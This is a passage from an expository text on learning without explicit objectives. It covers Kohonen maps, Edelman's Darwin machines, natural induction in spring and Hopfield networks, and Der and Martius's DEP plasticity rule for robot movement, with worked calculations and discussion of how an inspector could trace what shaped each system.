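In the first update of the example, a was 0.25 for unit 1, so its new weight of 0.25 is 75% starting value (0.1) and 25% input (0.7). Every later update shrinks the existing shares by the factor 1 − a and gives the new input a share of a. After T updates,

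- share of the starting value = (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − a_T)
- share of input t = aₜ(1 − aₜ₊₁)…(1 − a_T)

The shares always add up to 1. After the input of 0.7 and the four inputs of 0.3, unit 2's weight of 0.442 comes about 16% from its starting value, 16% from the first input and 68% from the other four. Unit 2 didn't win any of those four, so a list of the inputs it won would leave out most of what determined its weight.

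This calculation is exact, but it requires the starting weights, the inputs in order, and the schedules for s and σ. With these, an inspector can replay the training and recover every winner. The batch version needs less information. Once it has settled, each prototype is a weighted mean determined by the data and their current winners, regardless of input order.

The shares do not measure what would have happened without an input. Without the first input (0.7), unit 3, at 0.4, would have been nearest to 0.3 and won all four remaining inputs. The weights would have ended at about 0.1, 0.458 and 0.306, so the chain would still have been folded. The first input contributes less than 2% of unit 1's final weight and at most 25% of any unit's, yet the chain is in order only because of it. To find effects like this, an inspector has to rerun the training without the input.

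### Folds, starting values and labels

A fold may come from a mismatch between the data and the grid rather than from a failure of learning. Villmann and colleagues note that a grid with more or fewer dimensions than the data will generally break some neighbourhood relations. For example, a flat grid trained on data that fill a three-dimensional volume has to fold or leave gaps. Two units far apart on such a map may still have similar prototypes, so an inspector should compare the prototypes as well as their places on the grid.

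Starting weights can affect the final arrangement of a map even after their share of the current weights has shrunk to almost nothing. The three-unit chain has two ordered states, rising and falling, and the starting weights and early inputs determine which one it reaches. So there is usually no significance to whether a kind of input ends up on the left or right of a map.

A map's order can also come from its starting weights. Kohonen advises against random starting weights in practice and recommends spacing them regularly over the plane of the first two principal components, because this can speed up convergence by orders of magnitude. A map that starts this way is ordered before training, so crediting the learning rule with the order requires checking the initial weights.

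People assign the labels on a finished map. In the usual procedure, which Kohonen calls calibration, someone sorts the inputs into classes, and each unit takes the label of the class most common among the inputs it wins. A unit that wins 51 inputs of one class and 49 of another gets the same label as a unit that wins 100 of the first. Someone with a different list of classes could label the same map differently without changing a weight. People also choose the features and scales that define "nearest", which determines in advance which inputs count as similar.

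### From a map to behaviour

A map converts an input into a position on a grid. Wiskott and Sejnowski describe the goal of such maps as a representation that is "of further use to the system", a phrase that doesn't specify the use. To behave, a system also needs a body, a way to turn the position into movement, and surroundings that respond.

Models of the motor cortex, the part of the brain's surface that directs movement, show how much these additions matter. Surgical recordings from the 1930s suggested that neighbouring places in this area control neighbouring muscles, hence the familiar picture of a small human figure laid out across the brain. *Towards a model of the emergence of action space maps* (Urashima, 2014) reviews models that reproduce such body maps with Kohonen's algorithm. The inputs represent activity in different body parts, and parts that are often active together end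 up side by side on the map. Tom Stafford and Stuart Wilson used one of these models to test a proposal that the hand and face are neighbours in the brain's touch map because a foetus often has its hands against its face. The more strongly they correlated the hand and face inputs, the more likely the two were to end up close together.

These models have inputs but no actions. Urashima added a simulated body, an environment, and a simple controller that steers by temperature, and then varied the parts in turn. The maps reliably developed a body-like layout, but Urashima interprets them as maps of actions, in which sensory positions become movements that obtain a reward from the environment. Anyone looking for a goal in this system has to look first at the controller and the reward, which the designer added to Kohonen's rule.

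The interpretation follows the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who argues that the motor cortex groups movements with similar outcomes. Reaching and grasping, for example, often serve the same purpose, so the arm and hand are active together and become neighbours on the map. A map of actions can therefore look just like a map of the body. An inspector would need to have a record of the movements and their results, or to change which movements are useful and see whether the map changes, to decide between the two accounts.

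## Edelman's Darwin machines: selection among neuronal groups

In Urashima's model, a controller and a reward gave purpose to a map organised by Kohonen's rule. Gerald Edelman's Darwin machines also join neural maps to a body and a built-in signal of what is good, but Edelman held that such machines learn without instruction. Edelman, an American biologist, shared a Nobel Prize in 1972 for work on the structure of antibodies. The immune system makes many different antibodies before an infection occurs, then multiplies the cells whose antibodies happen to fit. Edelman thought the brain learns similarly, by strengthening some of the circuits it already has.

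### The theory of neuronal group selection

Edelman (1993), in *Neural Darwinism*, starts from the observation that the fine wiring of brains differs between individuals far more than engineers could tolerate in a machine, yet each animal develops the behaviour typical of its species. A newborn animal also meets a world that isn't already divided into labelled objects. Edelman concludes that the brain can't be a computer that follows instructions, and he treats the variation in wiring as the raw material of learning.

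Edelman's unit of selection is the neuronal group, a collection of hundreds to thousands of strongly interconnected neurons. During development, cells divide, migrate, grow branches and die, partly at random and partly under the influence of neural activity. This gives each brain region a primary repertoire, a large stock of groups with different wiring. Experience then strengthens some synapses and weakens others without major changes in anatomy. The groups this process favours form the secondary repertoire, and they are more likely to respond when similar signals return.

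In Edelman's theory, reentry coordinates different maps. Groups in the maps continuously exchange signals in both directions along many parallel connections. Suppose one map responds to an object's colour and another to its movement. The object activates a group in each map at the same time, so the connections between those groups strengthen, and activity in one later helps to activate the other. In a simulation with nine visual areas, Edelman and two colleagues found that reentry could link each object's features and keep them separate from those of other objects, without a master area to combine them.

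A varied repertoire of circuits is useful because of degeneracy, the ability of different circuits to do the same job. Degeneracy differs from redundancy, which means having identical spares. A degenerate repertoire doesn't need a perfect circuit for each task, because several imperfect ones can serve as starting points. *Synthetic neural modeling* (Reeke, Sporns and Edelman, 1990) describes the use of Darwin I, the first machine in the series, to study degeneracy in pattern recognition.

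### One selection step

Suppose three groups have strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The third happens to be active when a value signal fires, and its strength rises 20% to 0.24. The strengths now add up to 1.04, and dividing each by this total gives about 0.48, 0.29 and 0.23. If the third group is the active one every time the signal fires, it overtakes the second group at the third step and the first group at the sixth.

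This is a simplification of what the machines do, but it has the same form as a standard equation for natural selection:

new share = old share × growth factor / average growth factor

The average growth factor, weighted by the groups' shares, is 1.04 at the first step and about 1.046 at the second, and it approaches 1.2 as the third group takes over. As long as the groups' growth factors stay fixed, this average can't fall, so it is an implicit objective of the step. But the value signal determines which group has the highest factor. If the signal fires at times unrelated to the groups' activity, no group has a lasting advantage. If it never fires, the strengths stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

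### Darwin III: a simulated eye and arm

Darwin III exists entirely in a computer. It can't move around, but it has a movable eye and an arm with four joints. Its simulated neurons respond to visual contrast, to touch at the end of the arm and to the positions of the joints. Objects of different shapes move across its field of view. One random number generator chooses and moves the objects, and another drives the initial neural activity. Darwin III learns its movements using an anatomy specified by the modellers.

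Edelman sums up one of the machine's values as "seeing is better than not seeing". When an object strongly stimulates the centre of the retina, the simulation strengthens the synapses that were active shortly before. At first, the eye moves aimlessly. When it happens to land on an object, strengthening the synapses behind that movement makes the eye more likely to repeat it the next time an object appears in a similar position.

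After training, the eye jumped to objects and followed them. The arm, which at first moved in many directions from its standard position, now moved towards the target. Darwin III also sorted objects. The modellers gave it eight trials with each of 55 objects and counted how often it flailed its arm in response. The responses divided the objects into two classes, one of striped, bumpy objects and one of smooth or unstriped objects.

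When the modellers removed the value networks, the simulated animals showed "no convergent behavior". Edelman reports this in a single sentence, without the number of runs or a measure of convergence. He also concedes that the choice of networks and stimuli could have biased Darwin III towards the behaviour it learned. The design may therefore have introduced an objective, even though random numbers drove the objects and the initial activity.

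Darwin IV connected a simulated nervous system to a real wheeled robot, about a metre high, instead of a simulated environment. With training, it tracked a moving light, gathered coloured blocks and sorted them after testing them with an electrically conductive snout. Edelman reports that cutting or disturbing its value circuits prevented this behaviour too.

### Darwin VII: a robot that learns which blocks to avoid

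*Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* (Edelman, 2007) describes Darwin VII, a later robot with a camera, two microphones and a gripper. Its simulated brain has about 20,000 units and 450,000 connections, and each unit represents the average activity of roughly 100 neurons. The robot explores a black-walled enclosure scattered with metal cubes six centimetres wide. Some cubes have stripes on top and conduct electricity well, which counts as a good taste, while others have white blobs and conduct poorly, which counts as a bad one. The striped cubes also emit a higher tone than the others.

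Some of the behaviour is built in. The robot drives forward, backs away from the walls and closes its gripper on any block that enters it. Its connections for tracking blocks by sight have fixed strengths, which the modellers took from an earlier learning study. Fixed connections also run from the taste sensors to two motor areas, one for approach and one for avoidance. The robot acts when the activity of one motor area exceeds that of the other by more than 0.3. Before training, only taste produces a difference that large.

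Learning connects the areas for sights and sounds to the motor areas. In the article's supplement, Edelman gives the rule for connections that depend on value as

change in weight = V × [η·y·B(y) − ε·(weight − starting weight)]

Here y is the activity of the receiving unit, and η and ε are constants. B applies the sliding threshold of the Bienenstock-Cooper-Munro rule, so it is negative for low y and positive for high y. The last term pulls each weight back towards its starting value. The supplement also describes the activity of the sending unit as part of the rule, but the printed equation omits it. Anyone who implemented the equation as printed would get a different rule, one that strengthens a unit's active and inactive inputs alike.

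V depends on the activity S of the value area, which tasting a block triggers:

V = 1 + f × [S + (d − 1) × previous V] / d

The count d runs from 1 to 9 simulation cycles, each about 200 milliseconds long, while f rises from 0.1 to 1 and falls back to 0.1. If S stays at 0.5, V climbs from 1.05 to about 3.2 at the sixth cycle, a little over a second after the taste, and drops to about 1.2 by the ninth. Learning is therefore fastest shortly after the robot tastes a block.

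The modellers trained seven versions of Darwin VII, which had the same body and overall anatomy but different random connections and histories. At first, all seven versions picked up both kinds of block equally often. After ten encounters with each kind, they responded correctly more than 90% of the time, gripping striped blocks and backing away from those with blobs before tasting them. Edelman also ran reversal experiments, in which the pairing of pattern and taste was switched and the robot had to learn again.

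### Whether the value system is an objective

Without its value networks, Darwin III's behaviour did not converge, so selection alone was not enough for it to learn something useful. It still had local plasticity and a varied stock of circuits, but nothing favoured circuits that brought objects into view over those that did not. This result applies to one design and does not prove that useful adaptation always needs a value signal. Supporters of natural induction argue that some networks adapt with neither selection nor reward.

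Darwin III has an explicit objective in the sense that its designers chose stimulation of the central retina as the event to favour and built learning to make it more frequent. This objective is much less detailed than a list of correct eye movements. Edelman emphasises that no outside observer supplies the machine with a measure of error, and that nothing in it specifies how to track an object. Both points are correct, but a reward doesn't have to specify movements either. *Design Principles for Neurorobotics* (2022) recommends making this kind of choice, by giving robots a value system that embodies a basic assumption about what is good and bad for them.

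In Darwin VII, the designers' preference is harder to find. Both good and bad tastes activate the value area, and V never falls below 1, so V affects how fast the connections change but not which taste the robot prefers. That preference comes from the fixed wiring. A good taste drives the approach area while the robot is looking at stripes, which strengthens the connection from stripes to approach. A bad taste drives the avoidance area while the robot is looking at blobs, which strengthens the connection from blobs to avoidance. Someone who inspected the network only for a reward variable would find V but miss the connections that determine what the robot seeks.

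Edelman's articles report no run of Darwin VII without its value area. The formula suggests that V is 1 when that area is inactive. If so, removing the area would slow learning but not stop it, because taste would still drive the motor areas. A proper control would also have to cut the connections from taste to the motor areas.

A later machine, Darwin X, has an explicit reward. It searches an enclosure for a platform that its camera can't see, using coloured strips on the walls as landmarks. When an infrared sensor detects the platform, it triggers a reward of 1. The learning signal is the difference between this reward and the value area's activity 13 cycles earlier, which serves as a prediction. If that activity was 0.3, the signal is 0.7 and connections strengthen. This is temporal-difference learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. Over 16 trials with nine versions of Darwin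 X, the median search time fell from 532 seconds in the first four trials to about 224 in the last four.

Connections within Darwin X's model of the hippocampus, a brain structure needed for remembering places and events, change with activity alone. Value controls changes in the connections from the model hippocampus to the motor and value areas. Darwin X can therefore form much of its representation of places without a reward, but the reward determines how it uses that representation.

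### Crick's criticism and the evidence for groups

Edelman presented the full theory in a 1987 book, also called *Neural Darwinism*. Francis Crick, who shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, published a critique, "Neural Edelmanism", in 1989. The Scientist's *University Briefs* reported a talk at the University of California, San Diego, in which he also called the book's claims for itself misleading. Edelman wrote in his 1992 book, in a passage quoted in *A Spring-Powered Theory of Consciousness (5 of 6)*, that Crick disputed the existence of neuronal groups. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow also disputed it.

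This criticism threatens the whole theory, because Edelman wrote that the theory should be discarded if its prediction of neuronal groups failed. In his 1993 defence, he argues that cortical neurons have too many local connections to act alone. He also cites recordings from cats in which neighbouring neurons fired together about 40 times a second while a moving bar was in view. In monkeys, the borders between regions of the touch map stayed only one or two cells wide even as experience moved them, although the incoming fibres spread much farther. Edelman takes this as a sign that cells join or leave a region in groups.

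The recordings show that neighbouring neurons can act together, but not that learning selects whole groups. Strengthening individual synapses could also produce coordinated neighbours, as it does in Kohonen's map. The robots can't settle the question either, because the modellers assumed a form of grouping when they made each unit of Darwin VII represent about 100 neurons.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett criticised reentry as feedback under another name, according to the same online post. For Edelman, feedback corrects errors in a defined output through a single channel, whereas reentry runs in both directions through many channels and has no set output. The distinction matters when looking for an objective, because an error requires a target and reentry has none. However, many engineers use "feedback" more broadly than Edelman does, and in their sense Dennett is right.

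### Selection without copying

*Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function* (Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands, 2012) accepts that Edelman's theory involves selection but denies that it is truly Darwinian. Evolution requires replicators, which make copies that inherit their information, including any variations. A neuronal group that grows stronger makes no copies of itself. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* adds that the theory as first presented includes only one round of variation and selection, and suggests that "neural Darwinism" is therefore a misnomer.

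The lack of copying limits what the system can find. In the three-group example, selection can shift strength to the best group, but it can't produce a fourth. Evolution would copy the best group with small changes, test the copies and repeat, so improvements would accumulate. The Darwin machines are less limited than the example, because learning also changes connections within groups. *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology* classes Edelman's models as a kind of hill-climbing, which means exploring variations and exploiting those that work better. Hill-climbing can get stuck at a solution that every small change makes worse, even when a much better one exists elsewhere.

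Edelman had already acknowledged the difference in 1993, when he wrote that natural selection works by differences in reproduction and learning by differences in the amplification of synapses. He defended "neural Darwinism" as a metaphor and thought his critics misunderstood what selection is. The philosopher Justin Garson offers some support for a broader notion of selection. In *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (2012), he rejects the idea that only selection over evolutionary time can give a structure a function. His example is the brain structures that people use to read, a skill too recent to have evolved. On this view, a circuit can have the function of tracking objects because learning strengthened it for doing so, even if it was never copied.

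*Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics* argues for the rival theory, that brains could run a true evolutionary process, but concedes that no experiment has shown neurons copying circuits in the required way. Fernando and colleagues are right about the name and about the limits of selection without replication, but none of the results from the Darwin machines depended on copying. An inspector of such a machine therefore has no lineage of circuits to reconstruct and can concentrate on which existing connections grew stronger and what the value system was doing at the time.

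### Full records and degenerate circuits

The modellers saved the activity of every unit in Darwin VII and Darwin X at every cycle. At that time, recordings from behaving animals covered at most a few hundred neurons, according to *Brain-Based Devices for the Study of Nervous Systems* (Krichmar and Edelman, 2005). In Darwin X, the modellers could start from a unit that sends signals to the motor system and trace back through the connections to every unit that had contributed to its firing. They found that very many paths could lead to the same unit's response, which Edelman interprets as degeneracy.

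This makes lesion studies, which remove a part and observe what changes, easy to misread. If any one of three circuits can make a robot back away from a blob, removing each in turn and restoring it before the next test would leave the behaviour intact every time, and an inspector might conclude that none of them matters. The inspector would have to remove all three at once to discover their role. Testing combinations soon requires many tests, because 20 candidate circuits form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three.

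Cutting a value system can mislead in the opposite direction. Because the system influences learning throughout the network, one cut can have a large effect even if the learned behaviour is stored elsewhere. Removing the value system before training tests whether the machine needs it to learn, while removing it afterwards tests whether the machine needs it to perform. Edelman's brief report on Darwin IV doesn't distinguish between these experiments.

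Degeneracy also limits how far findings from one machine apply to another. The seven versions of Darwin VII behaved alike, but each developed its own patterns of activity in the visual area that distinguishes objects. A unit that responds to stripes in one version may do something else in another. All seven share the taste wiring, the learning rule and the pairing of stripes with good taste, so these explain the shared behaviour better than any list of important units.

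Even a complete record can't replace new trials with the robot. An inspector can feed the recorded camera images and sounds into a copy of the network with one circuit removed. But once the removal changes a movement, the recording no longer matches what the altered robot would have seen.

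## Natural induction: networks that adapt without selection or reward

Darwin III learned nothing useful once its modellers removed the value networks. In *Natural Induction*, Buckley, Lewens and colleagues (2024) claim that some networks can adapt without a value signal, reward or selection. They say the connections must give way slightly under stress, and something must disturb the network from time to time. They tested the claim on simulated masses joined by springs, so that no part of the system would be a product of evolution.

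### Fast settling and slow yielding

When someone pulls the masses out of place and lets go, friction brings them to rest within seconds. In a large network the springs can't all reach their natural lengths at once, so some stay stretched and others compressed. The stored energy is

V = sum over all springs of ½·k·(r − l)²

where k is a spring's stiffness, r its current length and l its natural length. The masses stop at a local minimum, where no small movement would lower V. A network can have many such minima, and the starting positions that lead to one of them form its basin.

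Real springs also creep. When a spring is held stretched, its natural length l slowly increases. In the model, l changes at a rate proportional to r − l. If a spring with a natural length of 10 is held at 12, and l closes 1% of the remaining gap each second, then after 100 seconds l is about 11.26 and the spring pulls with 37% of its original force. Creep lowers V too, so the motion of the masses and the creep of the springs reduce the same energy at different speeds.

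If left alone, the network would settle once and the springs would adjust to wherever the masses happened to stop. Buckley and colleagues showed this with 15 masses. After the springs had yielded at one resting state, more than 98% of random starts led back to it, so the network had formed a memory of an arbitrary state.

Disturbances change this by moving the masses to new positions without changing the spring lengths. The disturbances must be far enough apart in time for the masses to settle between them, but frequent enough for the network to visit many resting states before the springs change much. The springs then adjust to the whole collection of resting states.

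### Why yielding amounts to Hebbian learning

The same process is easier to calculate in a Hopfield network, a memory model that the physicist John Hopfield published in 1982. Each unit is either +1 or −1, and each weight is the same in both directions. The energy is

E = −½ × sum over all ordered pairs i ≠ j of wᵢⱼ·sᵢ·sⱼ

A positive weight lowers E when its two units agree, and a negative weight lowers it when they differ. The units update one at a time, each taking the sign of its weighted input. No update raises E, so E is a Lyapunov function for the states while the weights stay fixed.

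If the weights can yield as well, the change that lowers the energy of the current state is

change in wᵢⱼ = d·sᵢ·sⱼ

where d is small. This is a Hebbian rule, since it strengthens the connection between units that are in the same state.

If four units rest at (1, 1, −1, −1) and d is 0.1, each of the 12 ordered pairs contributes −0.05, so the energy of this state falls by 0.6. The state (1, −1, 1, −1) is orthogonal to the visited state, because it matches it in two units and differs in two, and the energy of this orthogonal state rises by 0.2. States that differ from the visited state in a single unit keep their old energy, so their energy relative to it rises by 0.6. A network that starts with one unit wrong is therefore more likely to correct it. Recalling a whole pattern from part of it in this way is called associative memory.

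Learning redistributes energy among the 16 states without changing the total. It lowers the energy of any state the network visits, good or bad, so a falling E is not evidence that the network is finding better solutions. A fair test has to score each new state with the original weights.

### How a network can find a state it has never visited

Richard Watson and others reported in 2011 that Hopfield networks could improve their own solutions by this process, as *Neural coordination can be enhanced by occasional interruption of normal firing patterns* (2014) recounts. Researchers now call the method the self-optimisation model. They set the starting weights to represent a problem, then repeatedly reset the units to random states, let them settle and apply a little Hebbian learning.

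Part of the improvement comes from repetition. In networks with many pairwise connections, deeper minima tend to have wider basins, so the network visits good solutions more often and learning widens their basins further. Repetition alone would favour only solutions the network had already found.

The rest comes from generalisation. Suppose a network of 12 units has weights of 1 between units 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6, and weights of 0.05 between all other pairs. The best state has every unit at +1 (or every unit at −1), with an energy of −6.15. Reversing both units in one of the three strongly weighted pairs gives a local minimum with an energy of −4.15, where the network can get stuck. Suppose the network has settled once in each of these three local minima and never in the best state. With d at 0.1, learning lowers the energy of each visited state by 7.0 and that of the unvisited best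 state by 7.8.

The best state gains most from the summed weight changes because the visited states make different mistakes. Most of the pairwise relations in the best state also hold in at least two of the three visited states, so the mistakes partly cancel. *Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks* (2025) describes the result as a wider basin for an optimum that was hard to find at first.

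Good solutions may not resemble those the network has already visited. If the best state had been orthogonal to all three, its energy would have risen by 1.8 and the network would have become less likely to find it.

### The spring simulations

In their generic case, Buckley and colleagues simulated 300 masses and connected half of all pairs with springs. They disturbed the network repeatedly and changed the spring lengths a little at each resting state. To score a resting state, they transferred the positions to a copy of the network with the original springs, let it settle and measured its energy. As a control, they gave the same disturbances to a network whose springs never yielded.

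They then separated the problem from the learner by using one set of perfectly elastic springs to represent an external problem and a second, weaker set that could yield. Before any learning, adding the weak springs barely changed the energies that the network reached. After the disturbances stopped, the network rested long enough for the weak springs to lose all their tension, leaving only the problem springs to hold the masses in place.

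In a final version, each mass had only two possible positions, up or down, and the problem was MaxCut. The goal in MaxCut is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that the connections between the groups have the greatest total weight. No known method solves every large case quickly.

Each version had ten runs. The results give the distance between the energy reached with learning and the average reached without it, in standard deviations (SD):

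| Problem | Runs beyond the threshold | Typical distance |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own starting energy | 8 of 10 beyond 3 SD | median 3.4 SD |
| External, continuous positions | 8 of 10 beyond 3 SD | average 3.0 SD |
| External, two positions (MaxCut) | 8 of 10 beyond 4 SD | not given |

Buckley and colleagues used the logarithm of the energy in the generic case because its distribution was closer to normal. If the normal curve holds that far into the tail, the unlearned network would settle into a state as good as the median run's about once in 3,000 tries. Restarting the unlearned network thousands of times might therefore match that result. But the learned network reaches such states reliably, and in the runs shown it found lower energies than the unlearned one did in the same number of attempts.

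### What is new if the energy was there all along

The masses and the springs both move in ways that lower the energy V, so the spring network had an implicit objective from the start. Buckley and colleagues accept this and regard settling by itself as trivial, since a ball rolling downhill also settles. Their new result is that the network gets better at reaching low values of its *starting* energy function, even though it moves according to one that learning has changed. In the cases where this works, the starting energy function is also an implicit objective of the slow process.

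They use "adaptation" to mean solving a problem better than a local search would, and improving with experience. They reject survival and reproduction as the measure because these belong to Darwin's explanation of adaptation and would settle the question in advance. Their definition is measurable, but it does not require the solution to be useful to the network. Darwin III's value system favoured seeing over not seeing, whereas natural induction could do so only if seeing happened to reduce the strain on the connections.

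The disturbances don't introduce a reward, since they are random and carry no information about which states are good. An outside objective is more likely to enter through the learning rate. In *On the use of associative memory in Hopfield networks*, Weber, Koch and colleagues (2023) ran the self-optimisation model on two logic problems. The first was to work out which of 50 people were liars from 34 statements they had made about each other. If Alice calls Dan a liar, exactly one of them is lying, so their two units must differ. The second was to find a two-colouring of a chessboard. The network solved both, but at learning rates of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the liars and 8 × 10⁻²¹ for the chessboard. With larger rates on the chessboard, it settled early on a wrong colouring and could not escape. Someone who tries several rates and keeps the one that works has selected for solving the problem. Buckley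 and colleagues agree that the rate matters, though they consider their central claim robust to the particular settings.

Whether the process is free of selection depends on the definition. Buckley and colleagues point out that there is no population and that no mass or spring survives at another's expense. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, uses a broader concept, in which populations and reproduction are only one way to perform selection. Under this concept, one could perhaps describe a resting state as a pattern that persists because the connections yielded to it. This would change the label without affecting the simulations, and the unvisited solutions would still need explaining.

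### Which problems suit it

Hebbian learning records which pairs of units tend to agree, so natural induction works best when the problem also consists of pairwise constraints. Buckley and colleagues call this assumption of pairwise structure the method's inductive bias, which allows it to generalise beyond its experience. Their spring problems fit the assumption by construction.

The network can fail to learn a rule that involves three units. Suppose the product s₁·s₂·s₃ must equal 1. The four states that satisfy this rule are (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Any two units agree in two of these states and differ in the other two, so if the network visits all four equally often, the weight changes cancel and it learns nothing about the rule.

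The network can also reach low energy and still fail at the task. Weber and colleagues had it colour a map of South America with two colours, although the map needs four. Each country had one unit per colour, and the energy counted broken rules, some requiring every country to have exactly one colour and others requiring neighbours to differ. They tried different weights on these rules and got different maps. They warn that learning can permanently lose critical information about a problem, after which the network produces solutions that look optimal but are inappropriate.

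Buckley and colleagues say they have not investigated connections that differ in the two directions, hidden units, or networks that oscillate instead of settling. Their disturbances also randomise every position. They expect partial disturbances, which are surely more common in nature, to give the network less varied experience to learn from.

An earlier workshop abstract, also titled *Natural Induction*, adds that sustained stress makes a network forget what it has learned. Constant pressure towards one result has an effect like overfitting, where a model fits recent data too closely to generalise.

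### The claim about evolution

Watson, Levin and Lewens (2025) argue in *Evolution by natural induction* that gene-regulation networks, metabolic networks and ecosystems meet the basic conditions for natural induction. They suggest that natural selection may sometimes preserve adaptations that natural induction had already produced.

Natural induction matters for ecosystems because, if it works outside simulations, an ecosystem could be adapted as a whole. Biologists often infer that this is impossible because ecosystems don't reproduce as units. But a network that meets the conditions for natural induction may still not adapt, since its learning rate, its disturbances and the structure of its problem also have to be suitable. The workshop abstract said the process "may be ubiquitous", but the 2024 article doesn't claim that even its conditions are common. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind*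 cites natural induction to support the view that adaptive complexity can arise independently of selection. The spring simulations show that this is possible in principle. Showing that it happened in an organism would require measuring how the organism's connections yielded and whether its later states were better by a standard fixed beforehand.

### What an inspector would find

In the Hopfield version, an inspector who has the starting and final weights can subtract the starting weights from the final ones to find how often each pair of units agreed at rest. In the 12-unit example, the weight between units 1 and 2 rose by 0.3, so they agreed in all three visits. The weight between units 1 and 3 fell by 0.1, so they agreed once and differed twice. The inspector can't recover the order of the visits this way, and different sets of states can produce identical weights.

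An inspector who has only the final weights can't separate this record from the original problem. In the generic case, the starting springs defined the problem, and learning changed those same springs. No component of the finished network represents the problem or scores a solution. Buckley and colleagues could measure improvement only because they had kept a copy of the original springs.

When the problem is external, it remains intact in the elastic springs, which are part of the network's surroundings. The yielding springs end up without tension, each with a natural length equal to the final distance between its two masses. Their lengths record only the last arrangement, and removing these springs would not move any of the masses. An inspector who removed them from the finished network could conclude that they had never mattered, although without them the masses would almost certainly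 have settled into a worse arrangement.

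## Der and Martius's robots: movement from a plasticity rule alone

The spring networks found better arrangements without a reward, but they did not act on anything. In *Novel plasticity rule can explain the development of sensorimotor intelligence*, Der and Martius (2015) argue that a local learning rule can produce coordinated movement in robots without the drives, curiosity, reward systems or selective pressures that researchers usually use to explain it.

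### One layer from sensors to motors

In the preprint version, *A novel plasticity rule can explain the development of sensorimotor intelligence* (2018), each joint of a simulated robot has a sensor that reports its angle x and a motor that pushes it towards a target angle y. The motors give way under load, as muscles do, so gravity or an obstacle can keep a joint from its target. One layer of weights connects sensors to motors:

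yᵢ = tanh(sum over all sensors j of Cᵢⱼ·xⱼ + hᵢ)

Cᵢⱼ is the weight from sensor j to motor i, and tanh keeps each command between −1 and 1. The threshold hᵢ is zero in most of the experiments. A humanoid robot with 18 joints and 18 sensors has 324 weights, no hidden layer and no internal clock.

### The rule, term by term

Plain Hebbian learning changes Cᵢⱼ in proportion to yᵢ·xⱼ, and this tends to freeze the robot. Suppose two joints rest at x = (0.6, 0.8) and the motor commands equal these angles. With a decay term, the weights settle at the products of the angles, which are 0.36 and 0.48 for motor 1 and 0.48 and 0.64 for motor 2. Ignoring tanh, these weights turn the posture (0.6, 0.8) into the command (0.6, 0.8), so the robot stays put. It would stay in many other postures for the same reason. Der and Martius report that plain Hebbian learning produced no continuous motion in their experiments,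 though they give no figures.

Differential Hebbian learning replaces the activities with their rates of change, so Cᵢⱼ changes in proportion to ẏᵢ·ẋⱼ, where a dot marks a rate of change. A motionless posture then no longer strengthens any weight. But ẏ still comes from the network, so if all the weights are zero, the commands stay at zero and the network can't learn, however hard someone pushes the robot.

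Differential extrinsic plasticity (DEP) replaces ẏ with an estimate based on what the body did next. An inverse model M takes the later sensor changes ẋ′ and estimates the motor changes that would have caused them:

τ·dCᵢⱼ/dt = (Mẋ′)ᵢ·ẋⱼ − Cᵢⱼ

The last term makes old correlations fade at a speed set by τ. For the humanoid, M pairs each joint with its own motor. The weight from joint j to motor i therefore moves towards the recent average of the product of joint j's velocity and joint i's velocity a moment later. If the ground pushes joint i, the resulting movement affects the weight as though the motor had caused it.

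For example, suppose joint 1 turns at 0.5 while joint 2 is still, and a moment later they turn at 0.3 and 0.4. The products for the weights from sensor 1 are 0.15 and 0.20, and those for the weights from sensor 2 are zero. The controller then divides the weights by their overall size, here 0.25, and multiplies them by a gain κ. With κ at 1.4, the weights from sensor 1 become 0.84 and 1.12.

Dividing every speed by ten would divide the products by a hundred but leave the normalised weights unchanged, so a slight twitch can produce a controller at full strength. With a low κ the robot comes to rest, and with a very high κ its movement becomes chaotic. Der and Martius look for values in between.

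The rule also favours rhythm. Suppose two joints swing so that the point (x₁, x₂) moves 30° round a circle at each step. Averaged over a cycle, the products are proportional to the matrix

| | From sensor 1 | From sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To motor 1 | 0.87 | −0.50 |
| To motor 2 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

This matrix rotates any point by 30°, so the controller commands the next position in the cycle. The movement produces weights that keep it going. Der and Martius derive this for small movements in a body that follows its commands without outside forces. Contact with the ground breaks those conditions, and their robots usually keep one rhythm for a while before changing to another.

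### Comparing the rules in one robot

Der and Martius ran a simulated six-legged robot three times: with differential Hebbian learning, with DEP, and with DEP plus extra connections in M. Because differential Hebbian learning could not start from zero weights, they gave it the weights from the DEP run after 10 seconds. At 45 seconds, they strongly disturbed the robot in all three runs.

Der and Martius measured the eigenvalues of the matrix MC, which approximates how one set of sensor readings leads to the next. Under differential Hebbian learning, only one eigenvalue was nonzero, so later readings could only be larger or smaller versions of a single pattern of joint angles. Under DEP, about five were nonzero. After the disturbance, the DEP robots changed their movement and the robot using differential Hebbian learning did not. These results come from one run per rule, and Der and Martius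 acknowledge that differential Hebbian learning can also produce continuous motion from other starting points.

Birrell, Abdulali and Iida (2022), an independent group at Cambridge, removed the body. In *Reach Space Analysis of Baseline Differential Extrinsic Plasticity Control*, they fed the output of two DEP neurons straight back as their next input. In this loop, DEP reduces to differential Hebbian learning with decay and normalisation, yet the neurons settled into rotations or back-and-forth oscillations. The rule can therefore generate a rhythm without legs or ground, and the body more likely contributes the form of the movement.

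### Crawling, walking and turning a wheel

The simulated humanoid started upright, just above the ground, with all its weights at zero. It fell onto its feet and then its arms, and the impact moved its joints enough to start learning. Its hips began to sway, other movements followed, and about four and a half minutes into the video it settled into a forward crawl. With weaker arms it developed a lower crawl. The threshold h also changed during these runs, which pushed each motor command back from its extremes. Der and Martius call this important for the organised movement.

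In another simulation, the humanoid sat on a stool with its hands fixed to the cranks of a heavy wheel. It pushed irregularly at first, then turned the wheel steadily. When Der and Martius put two robots at the same wheel, one on each crank, the robots came to turn it together. *Dynamical self-consistency leads to behavioral development and emergent social interactions in robots* reports that this typically took less than a minute.

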